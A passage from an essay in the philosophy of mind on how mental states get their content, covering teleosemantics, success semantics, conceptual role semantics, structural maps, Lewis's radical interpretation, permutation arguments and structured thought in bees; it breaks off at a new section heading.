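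Neander's formula also applies only to perception. Future events cannot cause present thoughts, so her theory needs an addition to cover thoughts about the future. Nor can natural selection directly explain most human concepts. Thinking about skyscrapers, for example, did not help our ancestors survive. Defenders of teleosemantics usually say that learning can also create functions. A child might learn a concept by being rewarded for some uses and corrected for others. If adults correct her because she has misused a *word*, the meaning of the word helps to fix the content of her concept. Whether this is circular depends on what explains the meaning of the word. Millikan can appeal to the word's own history, but a philosopher who follows Grice would have to appeal to the adults' thoughts.

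### A creature with no history

Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" goes home, greets Davidson's friends and makes remarks they find witty. But his parts have no history of selection, so on the usual account they have no functions. Standard teleosemantics therefore implies that he has no beliefs or desires, and that nothing he says is true or false in the way Davidson's remarks were. Davidson meant this as a possible objection to his own theory, which also made content depend on a creature's past.

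Most people find it hard to accept that Swampman has no beliefs. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about him may be wrong. If water is H2O, it could not have had a different chemical composition, even though in 1700 it was natural to think it could. Similarly, if beliefs are by nature states with a certain history, Swampman only seems to have them. The comparison is a fair reply, but it isn't independent evidence for the theory. Chemists identified water with H2O for reasons that had nothing to do with imaginary cases, and teleosemantics needs reasons of the same kind.

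David Papineau replies that the theory is about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that if a creature could have beliefs without such a history, then having a belief does not *consist in* having a state with that history. This is a good objection if we want to know what content consists in, but it matters less if, like Speaks, we want only a convincing picture of it.

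Other philosophers change the account of functions. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's heart and brain have functions as soon as he appears. Nicholas Shea still bases functions on history but requires less of it. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first but thinks he can acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from the results. This makes the conclusion less strange, though Swampman's first "Where am I?" would still not express a question. Shea's view also means a system can have content without having evolved.

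### The chicken and the caterpillars

In 1927 Frank Ramsey considered a chicken that avoids caterpillars of a certain kind because it has had unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that we might call such behaviour a belief that they are poisonous, and call the belief true if the behaviour is useful. He did not intend this account to cover beliefs that people express in words.

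J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs, in a theory called success semantics. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes Whyte's formula, which is roughly this:

- A belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that the actions it would cause, together with any desire, will fulfil that desire.

Suppose a hiker is carrying a flask, an example adapted from González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*. Whether she gets what she wants depends on what is in it:

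| Belief | Desire | Action | Result if the flask holds water | Result if the flask is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is water in the flask | To quench her thirst | Tips it to her lips | Success | Failure |
| There is water in the flask | To rinse a cut | Tips it over the cut | Success | Failure |
| The flask is empty | To keep a fast while seeming to drink | Tips it to her lips | Failure | Success |

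A person's belief that there is water in a flask leads to different actions depending on what she wants, but those actions all succeed under the same condition, that the flask contains water. That condition is the content of the belief. We can identify it without saying what the word "water" means or whether she speaks a language.

But we did have to say what she wanted. The thirsty hiker and the fasting hiker make the same movement. We need to know their desires already to work out from it that one believes there is water in the flask and the other believes there is none. A desire succeeds when what it is for comes about, so Whyte's formula explains the contents of beliefs by the contents of desires. If we then say that a desire is for whatever its owner's actions would bring about if her beliefs were true, the explanation is circular. Watching her for longer would help us guess, but each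 new action would also come from a belief and a desire together.

This circle doesn't involve language, but it still has to be broken. Papineau breaks it by starting with desires. On his view, a desire is for the effect that led selection or learning to favour desires of that type. Thirst, for example, is a desire to drink because it was selected for making our ancestors drink. Whyte's formula can then apply to beliefs without assuming any content.

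Papineau's proposal works less well for unusual desires. If John wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, no history of selection has favoured that desire. The proposal also has trouble with the desire for sunny weather, which does nothing to bring sunny weather about. Papineau could answer that simple desires and beliefs give content to concepts, which people can then combine into new desires. This seems the right kind of answer, but it needs to be worked out in detail, and it assumes that beliefs and desires have parts.

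Even simple desires have several useful effects. Hunger leads people to eat, which gives them nutrients, which helps them survive. Papineau says that a desire's content is the most immediate effect that the desire, as a distinct part of the body's workings, has the function of producing. For hunger, this is eating. Critics doubt that this always picks out a single effect, so the problem in the frog example may also arise for desires.

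### True beliefs and holes in the flask

Whether an action succeeds also depends on the person's other beliefs. The hiker may be right that there is water in her flask but wrong about which pocket it is in. Defenders of success semantics treat this problem like a set of simultaneous equations. Her belief about the water combines with different beliefs in different actions, and its content is what it contributes to the success of all of them.

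This does not help when the hiker fails because of something she has no belief about. She may correctly believe that she filled the flask this morning and still go thirsty because it has a hole in it. Whyte replies that people act only if they also believe that nothing will get in their way. If so, the hiker does have a false belief.

Nanay thinks that this reply fails on either of two readings. It might mean that people need the extra belief in order to act, but they do not seem to. The hiker has to lack the belief that her flask has a hole, but she does not have to believe that it has none, and people often try things that they know may fail. The reply might instead define the extra belief as whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, but then true beliefs guarantee success by definition, and we learn nothing from the theory.

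False beliefs can also lead to success. González de Prado Salas describes someone who wrongly thinks that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Whyte can reply that the same belief would lead to failure on other occasions, so this example is less damaging than the hole in the flask.

Nanay therefore applies Ramsey's idea only to the states that guide action most directly, such as those that represent where a cup is and how large it is as you reach for it. When such a state is correct, success is more likely but not guaranteed. González de Prado Salas argues that unforeseen obstacles are a problem even for this version. Nanay's restriction makes the theory more plausible, but it leaves out beliefs such as the road worker's, which may not affect what she does until hours later.

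Peter Godfrey-Smith raises a different worry, that success semantics makes it impossible to explain success by truth. We want to say that the hiker quenched her thirst *because* she was right about the water. But if being right just means having a belief that leads to success, this sounds like saying that she succeeded because she succeeded. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends such explanations against this objection. One reason to think they can work is that the content of her belief depends on many possible actions, so it can help explain why this particular one succeeded.

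José Luis Bermúdez thinks success semantics is probably wrong for people who have a language but is the right sort of theory for animals and infants. According to Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, this is one of several cases in which Bermúdez takes a theory that is too simple for human thought and applies it to simpler thinkers. The strategy makes sense as long as the theory fails for people because their thinking is more complex. But the problem of the hole in the flask doesn't depend on complex thinking, since chickens meet unexpected obstacles too.

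Bermúdez also limits what creatures without language can think. He argues roughly as follows:

1. To think a thought that contains NOT, a creature must be able to think about how the truth of one thought affects the truth of another.
2. To think about thoughts in this way, it must be able to think about sentences of a public language.
3. So only creatures with a public language can think thoughts that contain NOT.

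If this is right, language is needed again as soon as we move from the chicken's belief that the caterpillars are poisonous to the belief that they are *not*. Butterfill questions both premises. Thinking that the cat is not here seems to be about the cat and not about any thought. And Bermúdez reaches the second premise by ruling out other vehicles, although he admits that we know little about the vehicles of thought in creatures without language. Butterfill adds that even if grasping a thought were the same as understanding a sentence, we would still have to explain what understanding a sentence is, which is no easier.

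### Must a system already represent?

The chicken's behaviour can be useful, and the frog's visual system can have a function, only because their bodies are already organised to use information. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that theories of content therefore cannot explain how anything first came to represent the world. Representations, in Wu's sense, are states that are directed at something, that the system uses in a way that depends on what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards. Language models prompted the question, but the argument also applies to organisms.

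Wu accepts that natural selection does not presuppose representation, but sees a problem in the consumer. For teleosemantics to apply to the frog, some other part of the frog must already use the visual state to guide its behaviour, and Wu takes this to mean using the state *as* a representation. Explaining how frogs came to have such a system would then require an earlier one that used representations, and so on. Wu finds the same difficulty in Dretske's learning period, since a creature must already be suitably organised before it can learn what a state is to indicate.

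According to Wu, a theory that explains the first representation by a system that already uses representations assumes what it is meant to explain. Wu considers this worse than starting from something unexplained, as every explanation does. Geneticists could explain inheritance by genes before anyone knew what genes were made of, but they could not have explained the first thing that copied itself by appealing to genetic copying.

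A defender can reply by describing the consumer without mentioning representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about rabbits. A mutation gives some rabbits neurons that fire when a dog is in view, and the firing makes them freeze. Dogs notice these rabbits less often, so more of them survive and pass on the neurons. At first there is only a chain of causes from dogs to neurons to muscles. After many generations, the neurons have the function of making rabbits freeze when dogs are about, and the firing can be a false alarm, even though no rabbit ever had to use it *as* a sign of a dog.

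Wu anticipates such an answer and objects that a physical description does not explain why a state counts as a representation. But Millikan and Neander explain this by holding that representing, in its simplest form, consists in having this kind of function. They may be wrong, and critics such as Tyler Burge think that teleosemantics counts far too many things as representations. Shea's theory has additional requirements but has faced a similar charge. One requirement is that a system must produce the same result in response to different inputs, and a plant meets it, at least minimally, if it closes its flowers both when the temperature changes and when the light does. Counting too many things as representations would be a fault in these theories, but it would not make them circular.

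Wu's objection has more force against the claim that the rabbit's state is the same kind of thing as a belief. The rabbit in the story has no way to register that an alarm was false, so its state does not meet Wu's standard for being wrong. A defender could add a second mechanism that weakens the response when no dog attacks, and describe that too in terms of causes and past benefits. Wu allows that a theory could escape the objection this way, provided none of the added parts already relies on representation. A critic would then have to say which part does.

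## Fixing content for a whole system at once

The road worker can believe that the bridge is closed *and* the ferry is running. Causes and functions may explain why part of her thought is about the bridge and part about the ferry, but they don't obviously explain what joins the parts. A closed bridge can cause a belief, and flies can keep a frog alive, but *and* doesn't name an object or property that could do either. What joins the parts seems to depend on how she reasons with the whole thought. Some philosophers think much other content works similarly, so that a state is about something only as part of a system of states.

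### Inferences and the concept of "and"

Conceptual role semantics explains a concept by the part it plays in a thinker's reasoning. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke applies this idea to conjunction, the concept we express with "and". Let C be some way of joining two thoughts, and leave open what it means. Three kinds of inference matter:

- from the premises p, q to p C q
- from p C q to p
- from p C q to q

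According to Peacocke, conjunction is the concept C that a thinker possesses only if he or she finds these inferences "primitively compelling", and does so because of their forms. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, explains that this means the thinker finds the inferences compelling, has not derived them from other premises or principles, and does not need to check their correctness against anything else.

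Peacocke adds that C's contribution to the truth of a thought is whatever would make these inferences valid. Only the truth table for "and" does so. If p is false, p C q must also be false, or the inference to p would lead from a truth to a falsehood. The same goes for q. If p and q are both true, p C q must be true, or the inference to it would be invalid.

Peacocke also has a rule against circularity. An account of what it takes to possess a concept may not use that concept inside the thinker's own attitudes, meaning in a clause that gives what she believes, knows or wants. An account that did so would, in Peacocke's words, "take for granted what we wanted to explain". Compare two proposals:

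- A thinker has the concept of conjunction if she finds inferences of the three forms primitively compelling because of their forms.
- A thinker has the concept of conjunction if she believes that "p and q" is true exactly when p is true and q is true.

The proposal about inferences follows the rule. We may need the word "and" to state it, but it does not require the thinker to have any belief that contains the concept. The proposal about belief breaks the rule because the "and" in "p is true and q is true" is part of what she believes, and she could not believe it without already having the concept. Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, discusses a similar definition and points out that it is a good way to say what "and" *means*. It is circular only as an account of what it takes to have the concept.

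The rule allows an account of the concept of red to mention red things. For example, the account can require a thinker to be disposed to judge "that is C" when she sees something red in good light, because "red" here describes the thing in front of her. The account would break the rule if it required her to judge "that is C" whenever she believes that something is red.

Peacocke's rule does not by itself exclude public language. Someone could propose that a person has the concept of arthritis only if she uses the word "arthritis" as doctors do. This proposal mentions a word but does not put the concept inside her attitudes, so the rule allows it. The account of conjunction mentions only transitions between thoughts, so a creature without a language might satisfy it. Peacocke does not identify concepts with inner words either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains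 that he thinks one concept can have different mental representations in different people.

Peacocke's account could still involve language because he accepts Burge's view that a community's use of "arthritis" helps to settle what its members believe, even if they only partly understand the word. Ludwig objects that if people can believe they have arthritis without possessing the concept, then using the concept to describe their beliefs no longer presupposes that they possess it, and the rule loses its point. But Ludwig also finds nothing in the account of concepts that depends on Burge's view, so Peacocke could give up that view.

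### Does the circle return through "form"?

Fodor thinks that Peacocke's own definition is circular after all. Peacocke has to require that the thinker accept the inferences *because of their form*, since otherwise someone could qualify by having a strange reflex, or a disease that Fodor calls "conjunctivitis". Fodor can think of only two things that "form" might mean here, and he thinks that neither works:

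1. It might mean logical form. But the logical form of "John swims and Mary swims" is "P and Q", which still contains "and". Someone who accepts an inference on account of that form already has the concept.
2. It might mean the arrangement of the symbols. But the inference is valid because of what "and" means, and not because of how the symbols are arranged. To accept it *as valid*, the thinker has to understand "and" already.

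Ludwig raises the related worry that recognising the form of an inference already requires some fairly general concepts, since a thinker must at least see that something connects two thoughts.

Peacocke could answer that the thinker does not have to recognise the form. The form might just cause her to draw the conclusion, as the shape of the & sign causes a machine to copy whatever is to its left. Fodor would reply that this makes her inference a reflex. But an inference differs from a reflex in its later effects. If the worker infers that the ferry is running, she can use the conclusion to plan her journey, and she may give it up if she learns that her source was unreliable. If we can describe these effects without mentioning the concept of conjunction, the definition is not circular, though it now depends on much more of her thinking than three inferences.

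Fodor proposes instead that having the concept of conjunction is just being able to think conjunctive thoughts, which are true exactly when both of their parts are true. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't explain what makes the truth of these thoughts depend on their parts in that way, which Peacocke was trying to explain.

### Which inferences matter for "dog"?

Conjunction is an unusually easy case because its truth table captures everything "and" contributes. Most concepts figure in countless inferences, and it is hard to say which of them a thinker must accept to have the concept. If every inference counted, two people who disagreed about anything to do with dogs would have different concepts of a dog, and so would not really be disagreeing. If only some count, there must be a principle that selects them, and Fodor, in *Unpacking a dog*, doubts that there is one. Even the inference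 from "dog" to "animal" might not be essential. If dogs turned out to be Martian robots, people could reject that inference and still understand "dog".

Peacocke distinguishes concepts by asking whether swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. Fodor replies with the example of a man who died because he did not know that "flammable" and "inflammable" mean the same. That fact would have been informative to him, although the two words express one concept. Peacocke could say that the man did not fully understand one of the words. But then the test relies on full understanding, and explaining that as knowing which concept the word expresses would be circular.

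Many accounts also require the thinker to be able to recognise examples. Fodor objects that someone might sort dogs from other things only by their barking, and so have the concept of a barker without the concept of a dog. Seeing how she sorts a silent dog could reveal this, but no such test can distinguish sorting triangles from sorting closed three-sided figures, because anything that is one must also be the other. To say that she is sorting triangles *as triangles*, we seem to have to use the concept of a triangle to describe the content of her attitudes, which Peacocke's rule forbids.

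Another problem is that abilities to recognise things do not combine as concepts do. Fodor's example is an imaginary night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise by day and night-fliers by night, so someone good at spotting both may be unable to spot a night-flying bluebird. Yet she can think about one as soon as she has the concepts in the description.

These objections make it unlikely that inference and recognition can explain every concept. Inference may still contribute to a concept's content, and for "and" it may contribute everything. Ludwig thinks that any account of this kind also has to mention experience or the thinker's surroundings to explain concepts such as red.

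### Maps and the use of a match

Angus's mental map suggests another way states could acquire their contents as a group. Several dots on a blank sheet can show how far apart villages are, even though a single dot shows nothing about where a village is. Artiga (2026) traces this approach to Frank Ramsey's remark that beliefs are maps by which we steer.

A set of inner states corresponds structurally to a domain if we can pair the states with things in the domain so that relations among the states match relations among the things. For example, suppose a walker's map shows three villages, with Alder 2 cm from Birch, Birch 3 cm from Cole, and Alder 4 cm from Cole. If the actual distances are 2, 3 and 4 km, in the same order, the map corresponds structurally to the villages.

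The matching relations do not have to be of the same kind. On a contour map, the closeness of the lines corresponds to the steepness of the hill. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* uses this example to illustrate Nicholas Shea's definition, in which a relation among vehicles represents a relation among the things they represent.

Shea and others require a system to *use* a match for it to count as representation, because almost anything matches something. A pattern of cracks in a ceiling might match the roads of a town that nobody in the house has heard of. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) cites Lee and Calder's summary of this requirement. In that summary, the system has a task, such as getting to a place, and the outcome depends on a part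 of the system that resembles things relevant to the task. Success depends on how close the resemblance is. The walker's map meets these conditions if she plans her route by it and would get lost more often with a less accurate one.

Rats seem to have something similar. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain, are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another and so tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs this network while the rat stays where it is, and uses the connections between cells to find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, the rat uses a match between its brain and its surroundings without needing words.

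Use also explains how a map can be wrong. Suppose a printer puts Cole's dot in the wrong place. The map no longer matches the valley, but it matches some other possible valley. If maps represented whatever they matched, this map would be accurate, and no map could be wrong. It is wrong because the walker uses it to get around *this* valley. Artiga doubts that any notion of structural representation can play the role that recent theories require of it.

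### Interpreting Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) starts from the whole person. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, but nothing about what Karl believes, desires or means. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine the rest, not how anyone could find it out, and he introduces an all-knowing interpreter only to make the question vivid. The physical facts include how Karl's fingers move, but not that he is signing a cheque, because that description already attributes intentions to him.

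Two of Lewis's principles do most of the work in finding Karl's beliefs and desires:

- **Rationalization:** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Of the things he could do, the one he does should have the highest expected value for him.
- **Charity:** Karl should believe and desire roughly what we would have believed and desired with his evidence and training. This includes the mistakes we would have made.

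The road worker example shows how they fit together. Suppose driving home over the bridge takes her 10 minutes if it is open and 40 if it is closed, because she has to turn back. The long way always takes 20. If she thinks the bridge is closed with probability *p*, she should expect the bridge route to take 10(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 10 + 30*p* minutes. This is more than 20 if *p* is greater than one third. So if she takes the long way and only wants to get home quickly, she must be at least one-third confident that the bridge is closed.

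But she might instead be sure that the bridge is open and be taking the long way for the view. Her driving fits both interpretations, just as the hiker's movements in the success semantics example fitted different pairs of beliefs and desires. Lewis can use charity to choose between them. Light from a barrier across the bridge reached her eyes this morning, and anyone who reasons much as we do would have concluded that the bridge was closed. Charity thus links her beliefs to what has happened to her, in addition to the link with her actions that rationalization provides.

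Davidson also uses a principle of charity, but his interpreter, as Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true. Lewis objects that this puts too much weight on beliefs as people express them in language and too little on what people do without speaking. His preferred method has three steps:

1. Find Karl's beliefs and desires from his evidence and all his behaviour. His speech counts here only as more behaviour, with no special importance.
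2. Use those beliefs and desires to find what his sentences mean, through Lewis's convention of truthfulness and trust.
3. Use those meanings to work out how Karl would express his beliefs and desires in his own language.

Language plays no part in fixing content until the second step, so this is a thought-first method. Lewis's theory is about persons, but nothing in the first step seems to prevent us from applying it to Malcolm's dog. However, Lewis only hopes that the first step can stand alone. If behaviour and evidence left Karl's beliefs too indefinite, we would have to find his beliefs and meanings together, and Lewis says this would be "no great defeat". It would make little difference to his claim that the physical facts settle everything, but it would turn his account of Karl into a no-priority view.

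Dennett's version, the intentional stance, applies more widely. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this reliably works, Dennett thinks, the system really has those beliefs. It doesn't need a separate internal state for each one, just as the chess program didn't need one for its belief about its queen. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may sometimes be equally good. Lewis accepts this for people with confused desires, whom no interpretation fits perfectly. But if someone proved that two quite different interpretations of Karl's beliefs both fitted perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we had missed a constraint.

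### Three crossings and two names

All these accounts share a difficulty because they rely on how the parts of a system fit together. In a simple example, a river has three crossings: a bridge and a tunnel, which are closed, and a ferry, which is running. A very simple thinker has two inner names, BRIDGE and FERRY, and one predicate, CLOSED. It has no name for the tunnel.

We can now replace the bridge with the ferry, the ferry with the tunnel, and the tunnel with the bridge throughout the interpretation. BRIDGE now refers to the ferry. CLOSED used to apply to the bridge and the tunnel, so it now applies to the ferry and the bridge.

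| | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE refers to | the bridge | the ferry |
| FERRY refers to | the ferry | the tunnel |
| CLOSED applies to | the bridge and the tunnel | the ferry and the bridge |
| BRIDGE CLOSED | true | true |
| FERRY CLOSED | false | false |
| SOMETHING CLOSED | true | true |
| EVERYTHING CLOSED | false | false |

Every sentence keeps its truth value under the permuted interpretation. Each name now refers to the replacement of the object it used to refer to, and CLOSED now applies to the replacement exactly when it used to apply to the original object. Simple sentences are therefore true or false as before, and so are sentences built with NOT, AND or OR, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. Sentences about something or everything also keep their truth values, because the replacements are the same three crossings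 in a different order. The method works for any number of objects, and for relations as well as predicates.

The result does not depend on what is closed today. We can let CLOSED apply to the ferry whenever the bridge is closed, to the tunnel whenever the ferry is closed, and to the bridge whenever the tunnel is closed. BRIDGE CLOSED is then true in the same possible situations on both interpretations.

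Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the situations in which it is true, so on his view the permutation leaves the content of every whole belief unchanged and alters only what the parts contribute. Lewis had conceded in 1974 that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not determine what the words in them mean. But this is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that BRIDGE is about bridges. The thinker's inferences cannot settle what BRIDGE is about, because they relate symbols to one another and the permutation does not change them.

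### Newman's and Putnam's results

The mathematician Max Newman found a more damaging version in 1928. Bertrand Russell had recently defended a causal theory of perception in *The Analysis of Matter*, arguing that we know the unperceived causes of our experiences only by their structure (Demopoulos and Friedman discuss the book in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*). Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that we would then know almost nothing about these causes, because saying only that *some* relation gives a set of things a certain structure tells us only that the set has enough things in it.

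The walker's map shows why. We can pair its dots for Alder, Birch and Cole with a coin, a teapot and Saturn, then define a relation, "nearer\*", that holds among the three objects exactly as "nearer" holds among the dots. The coin is nearer\* to the teapot than to Saturn because Alder's dot is nearer to Birch's than to Cole's. So the map corresponds structurally to these objects as well as to the villages, and we could do the same with any three things. If any relation may count, structural correspondence fixes only the number of things the map represents.

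Hilary Putnam later drew a similar conclusion about language, and Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with anticipating the argument. Putnam argued that if our words refer to whatever would make our whole theory of the world true, then almost any theory is true in almost any world, because some way of assigning things to words will nearly always make it true. This affects whole beliefs as well as their parts. If a repair crew reopens the bridge while the tunnel stays closed, the worker's belief BRIDGE CLOSED should become false. But we can make it true by taking BRIDGE to refer to the tunnel, and if truth is the only test, nothing rules this out. Nobody with consistent beliefs could then be wrong about anything, provided that the world contained enough things.

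Lewis finds this conclusion so incredible that he thinks there must be a further constraint on reference, even if we never discover it. He generally prefers to explain the contents of beliefs before the meanings of words, but he thinks Putnam's problem would then arise for beliefs too. An interpreter could change both the beliefs and the desires they attribute to Karl, so that the new ones still gave him reasons to do what he does.

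### Three ways to rule out the wrong interpretations

The most obvious reply is that BRIDGE cannot refer to the ferry, because the bridge caused the worker to acquire and use BRIDGE. Causal links exclude the permuted interpretation. They also exclude Saturn from the walker's map, unless Saturn affected the mapmaker.

Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "BRIDGE refers to what causes it" to our beliefs, an interpreter can reinterpret "causes" too, and make the sentence true on the permuted interpretation. Lewis, following Michael Devitt, thinks that this misunderstands the proposal. The constraint is that the bridge must actually cause BRIDGE, whether or not anyone says so, rather than that our *statement* about causes must come out true. This seems right. We may never be able to satisfy a sceptic who keeps asking what "causes" refers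 to, but that is a limit on our arguments, and the bridge would still cause people's thoughts if nobody had a theory of reference.

Another reply appeals to how a system uses its states. The walker's map matches the coin, the teapot and Saturn, but whether she gets to Cole depends on where the villages are. Williams points out that a system's states may also match one thing because the system uses their match with another. Suppose the bus time between any two villages is proportional to the distance. The map then matches the bus times as well. If roadworks doubled one of the times without changing the distance, the map would be just as useful to someone on foot, so the walker is using its match with the distances.

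Use can do this only if we can say what counts as success. Defining success by what the walker wants would bring back the circle in success semantics, so Shea defines it by functions that come from selection or learning. His theory of structural correspondence therefore still needs an account of functions, and it takes on any problems that account has.

Lewis's own reply is that words and thoughts have better referents in the few things and classes whose boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. Most things and classes are a jumble, such as his example of an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Lewis took the idea from G. H. Merrill but made it a matter of degree. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and metal things a more natural class than green things. Other things being equal, the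 right interpretation is the one with the more natural referents. The permuted CLOSED does badly on this test because it applies to the ferry depending on what has happened to the bridge, and "nearer\*" does even worse.

Charity may require the same preference. Every barrier the worker has seen stood in front of a closed road. Her experience also fits the rule that barriers mean a closed road until next Tuesday and an open one after that. We think she should expect a barrier to mean a closed road next Wednesday too, but only because we find that rule a strange way to generalise.

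Philosophers disagree about how much Lewis wanted naturalness to explain. According to Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, the usual reading is that a predicate means the most natural property that more or less fits its use, but Wolfgang Schwarz considers this a misinterpretation. Naturalness also cannot fix all content by itself. If two identical ferries work the same river, swapping them leaves every class equally natural, so only some connection with one of the ferries can make a passenger's thought about that one. A frog's state may represent frog food, which is not an especially natural class. Naturalness therefore seems most useful for choosing between interpretations that causes and use leave open.

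### Anchors without words

Conjunction needs no outside anchor of its own, because permuting objects does not affect its truth table. But it can only join thoughts that are already true or false, and most of those thoughts contain concepts whose role in inference does not determine what they apply to. Conceptual role semantics needs an anchor for these concepts, and Peacocke's account of red supplies one by mentioning the red things a thinker sees. Structural correspondence needs an anchor to settle which of the many domains that match a map the map represents. Lewis's account already has two anchors, since Karl's evidence comes from his surroundings and his actions take place in them, but it probably also needs the preference for natural properties.

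None of these anchors has to depend on language. A bridge can affect a brain, a rat can reach its goal, and silver things can resemble one another without any word having a meaning. The account would presuppose language again if it said that causes matter only because speakers have *decided* to use words that way. Lewis warns that this would also bring back Putnam's problem, because an interpreter could reinterpret the decision like anything else people say or think.

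Some thoughts are anchored through words. For example, someone who knows only the name of the town Berdichev can think about the town through its name. But people who knew the town directly can anchor the name.

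## Testing for structured thought in animals and in people who have lost language

Causes, functions and use may explain how a state in a rat's brain comes to be about a place, but they don't show that the rat has thoughts with separable parts, like the road worker's thought that the bridge is closed and the ferry is running. Davidson denied that creatures without words have such thoughts. To test his claim, researchers need a criterion for structured thought that does not mention words.

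### Recombining the parts of a thought

Gareth Evans offered a criterion of this kind, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If the worker can think that the bridge is closed and that the ferry is crowded, and these thoughts have parts, she should also be able to think that the bridge is crowded and that the ferry is closed. The constraint requires that anyone who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G, for any property G they have a conception of, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* they can think about. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as a crowded prime number.

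The constraint concerns what a thinker *can* think, so the worker satisfies it even if she has never wondered whether the ferry is crowded. This makes the constraint hard to apply to animals, because their behaviour is evidence of the thoughts they have, and only indirect evidence of the thoughts they could have.

Evans meant the constraint to apply to theories of human thought. As *Varieties of the generality constraint* points out, later philosophers have used it for other purposes, and arguments go wrong when philosophers don't specify which version they mean. If full recombination is part of the definition of a concept, an animal that can recombine only most of its representations has no concepts. Suppose a pigeon can tell 20 pecks from 40 but not 20 from 21. Its representations of quantity do not combine freely, but they still guide its behavior. Jacob Beck uses pigeons' comparisons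 of quantities to argue that some mental content is not conceptual, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*.

### One piece of information, two journeys

Peter Carruthers thinks that even honeybees have structured beliefs. In *On being Simple Minded*, he asks for more than Dennett does. The bee must have information states and goal states that are really distinct, both must have parts, and the way they interact must depend on those parts. Being able to predict the bee's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent isn't enough.

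Much insect behaviour fails this test. A *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to look round. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and goes in to look again, and it will repeat this indefinitely. A fixed sequence of actions, each triggered by the last, explains this behaviour, so there is no need to attribute beliefs to the wasp.

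Bees are more flexible. A forager that has found nectar dances in the dark hive, in a figure of eight on a vertical surface. The angle of the middle stretch from the vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the number of waggles gives the distance. Bees that follow the dance can then fly to the food, and a bee that has fed can fly home. Carruthers argues that the same item of information guides both journeys:

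| | Outward journey | Return journey |
|---|---|---|
| Stored information | Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive | Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive |
| Present position | At the hive | At the nectar |
| Goal | Nectar | The hive |
| Action | Fly 200 metres north | Fly 200 metres south |

The stored information is the same in both columns, but the bee flies in opposite directions because its position and goal have changed. The hiker's belief about her flask also led to different actions when it combined with different desires. From the bee's case, Carruthers also concludes that the bee's states must have parts for the goal to connect with.

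A critic could suggest that the bee's stored information does not include nectar. The dance does not indicate what the food is, and other bees find out by sampling what the dancer is carrying. Perhaps the taste of nectar switches on a routine for flying wherever the dance indicates. Carruthers replies that bees do not dance for a rich source if it is too far away, and that other bees ignore dances for such sources. Both behaviors require combining the distance with the value of the food. A bee might instead have a separate system for each kind of journey, but Carruthers counts at least five that it would need, including one for scouting and one for deciding whether to dance. Each would have to work out directions and distances separately, which seems wasteful.

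One reason to doubt that bees satisfy the generality constraint is that, although they represent where nest sites are in relation to the hive, probably no bee ever represents that one possible nest site is 200 metres north of another. Carruthers answers that never having a thought is different from being unable to have it. Few people have ever thought that mountains are harder to eat than rocks, yet anyone with the concepts can think it. This is a good answer if bees have mental maps, since the relation between the two sites would already be on the map. But the evidence for maps is disputed. James Gould reported that bees released at an unfamiliar place flew directly to a food source if they could see a prominent landmark, but other researchers could not replicate the result. Later experiments showed that bees can get home from places they have never foraged, though they might do this by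 associating each landmark with a direction home.

Carruthers's answer is less convincing if bees have only a list of directions to and from the hive. He says that they then cannot work out how two sites are related, and that this limits their reasoning, not the structure of their beliefs. But such a list needs no symbol for the hive. It could work like a delivery firm's form that has blanks for the goods, the distance and the direction, with the words "from the depot" already printed on it. A driver can use the form to go out and, by reversing the direction, to come back, but nobody can use it to record how far one customer lives from another. The bee's two journeys are good evidence that it stores something with at least a few separate parts, but weaker evidence that these parts correspond to the subject and predicate of "Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive". Assuming that they do would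 be structural mirroring.

Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, distinguishes several versions of the constraint and argues that the well-motivated ones support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. The driver's form would satisfy a version that requires only *some* recombination, but not Evans's version.

### Thinking about what is not there

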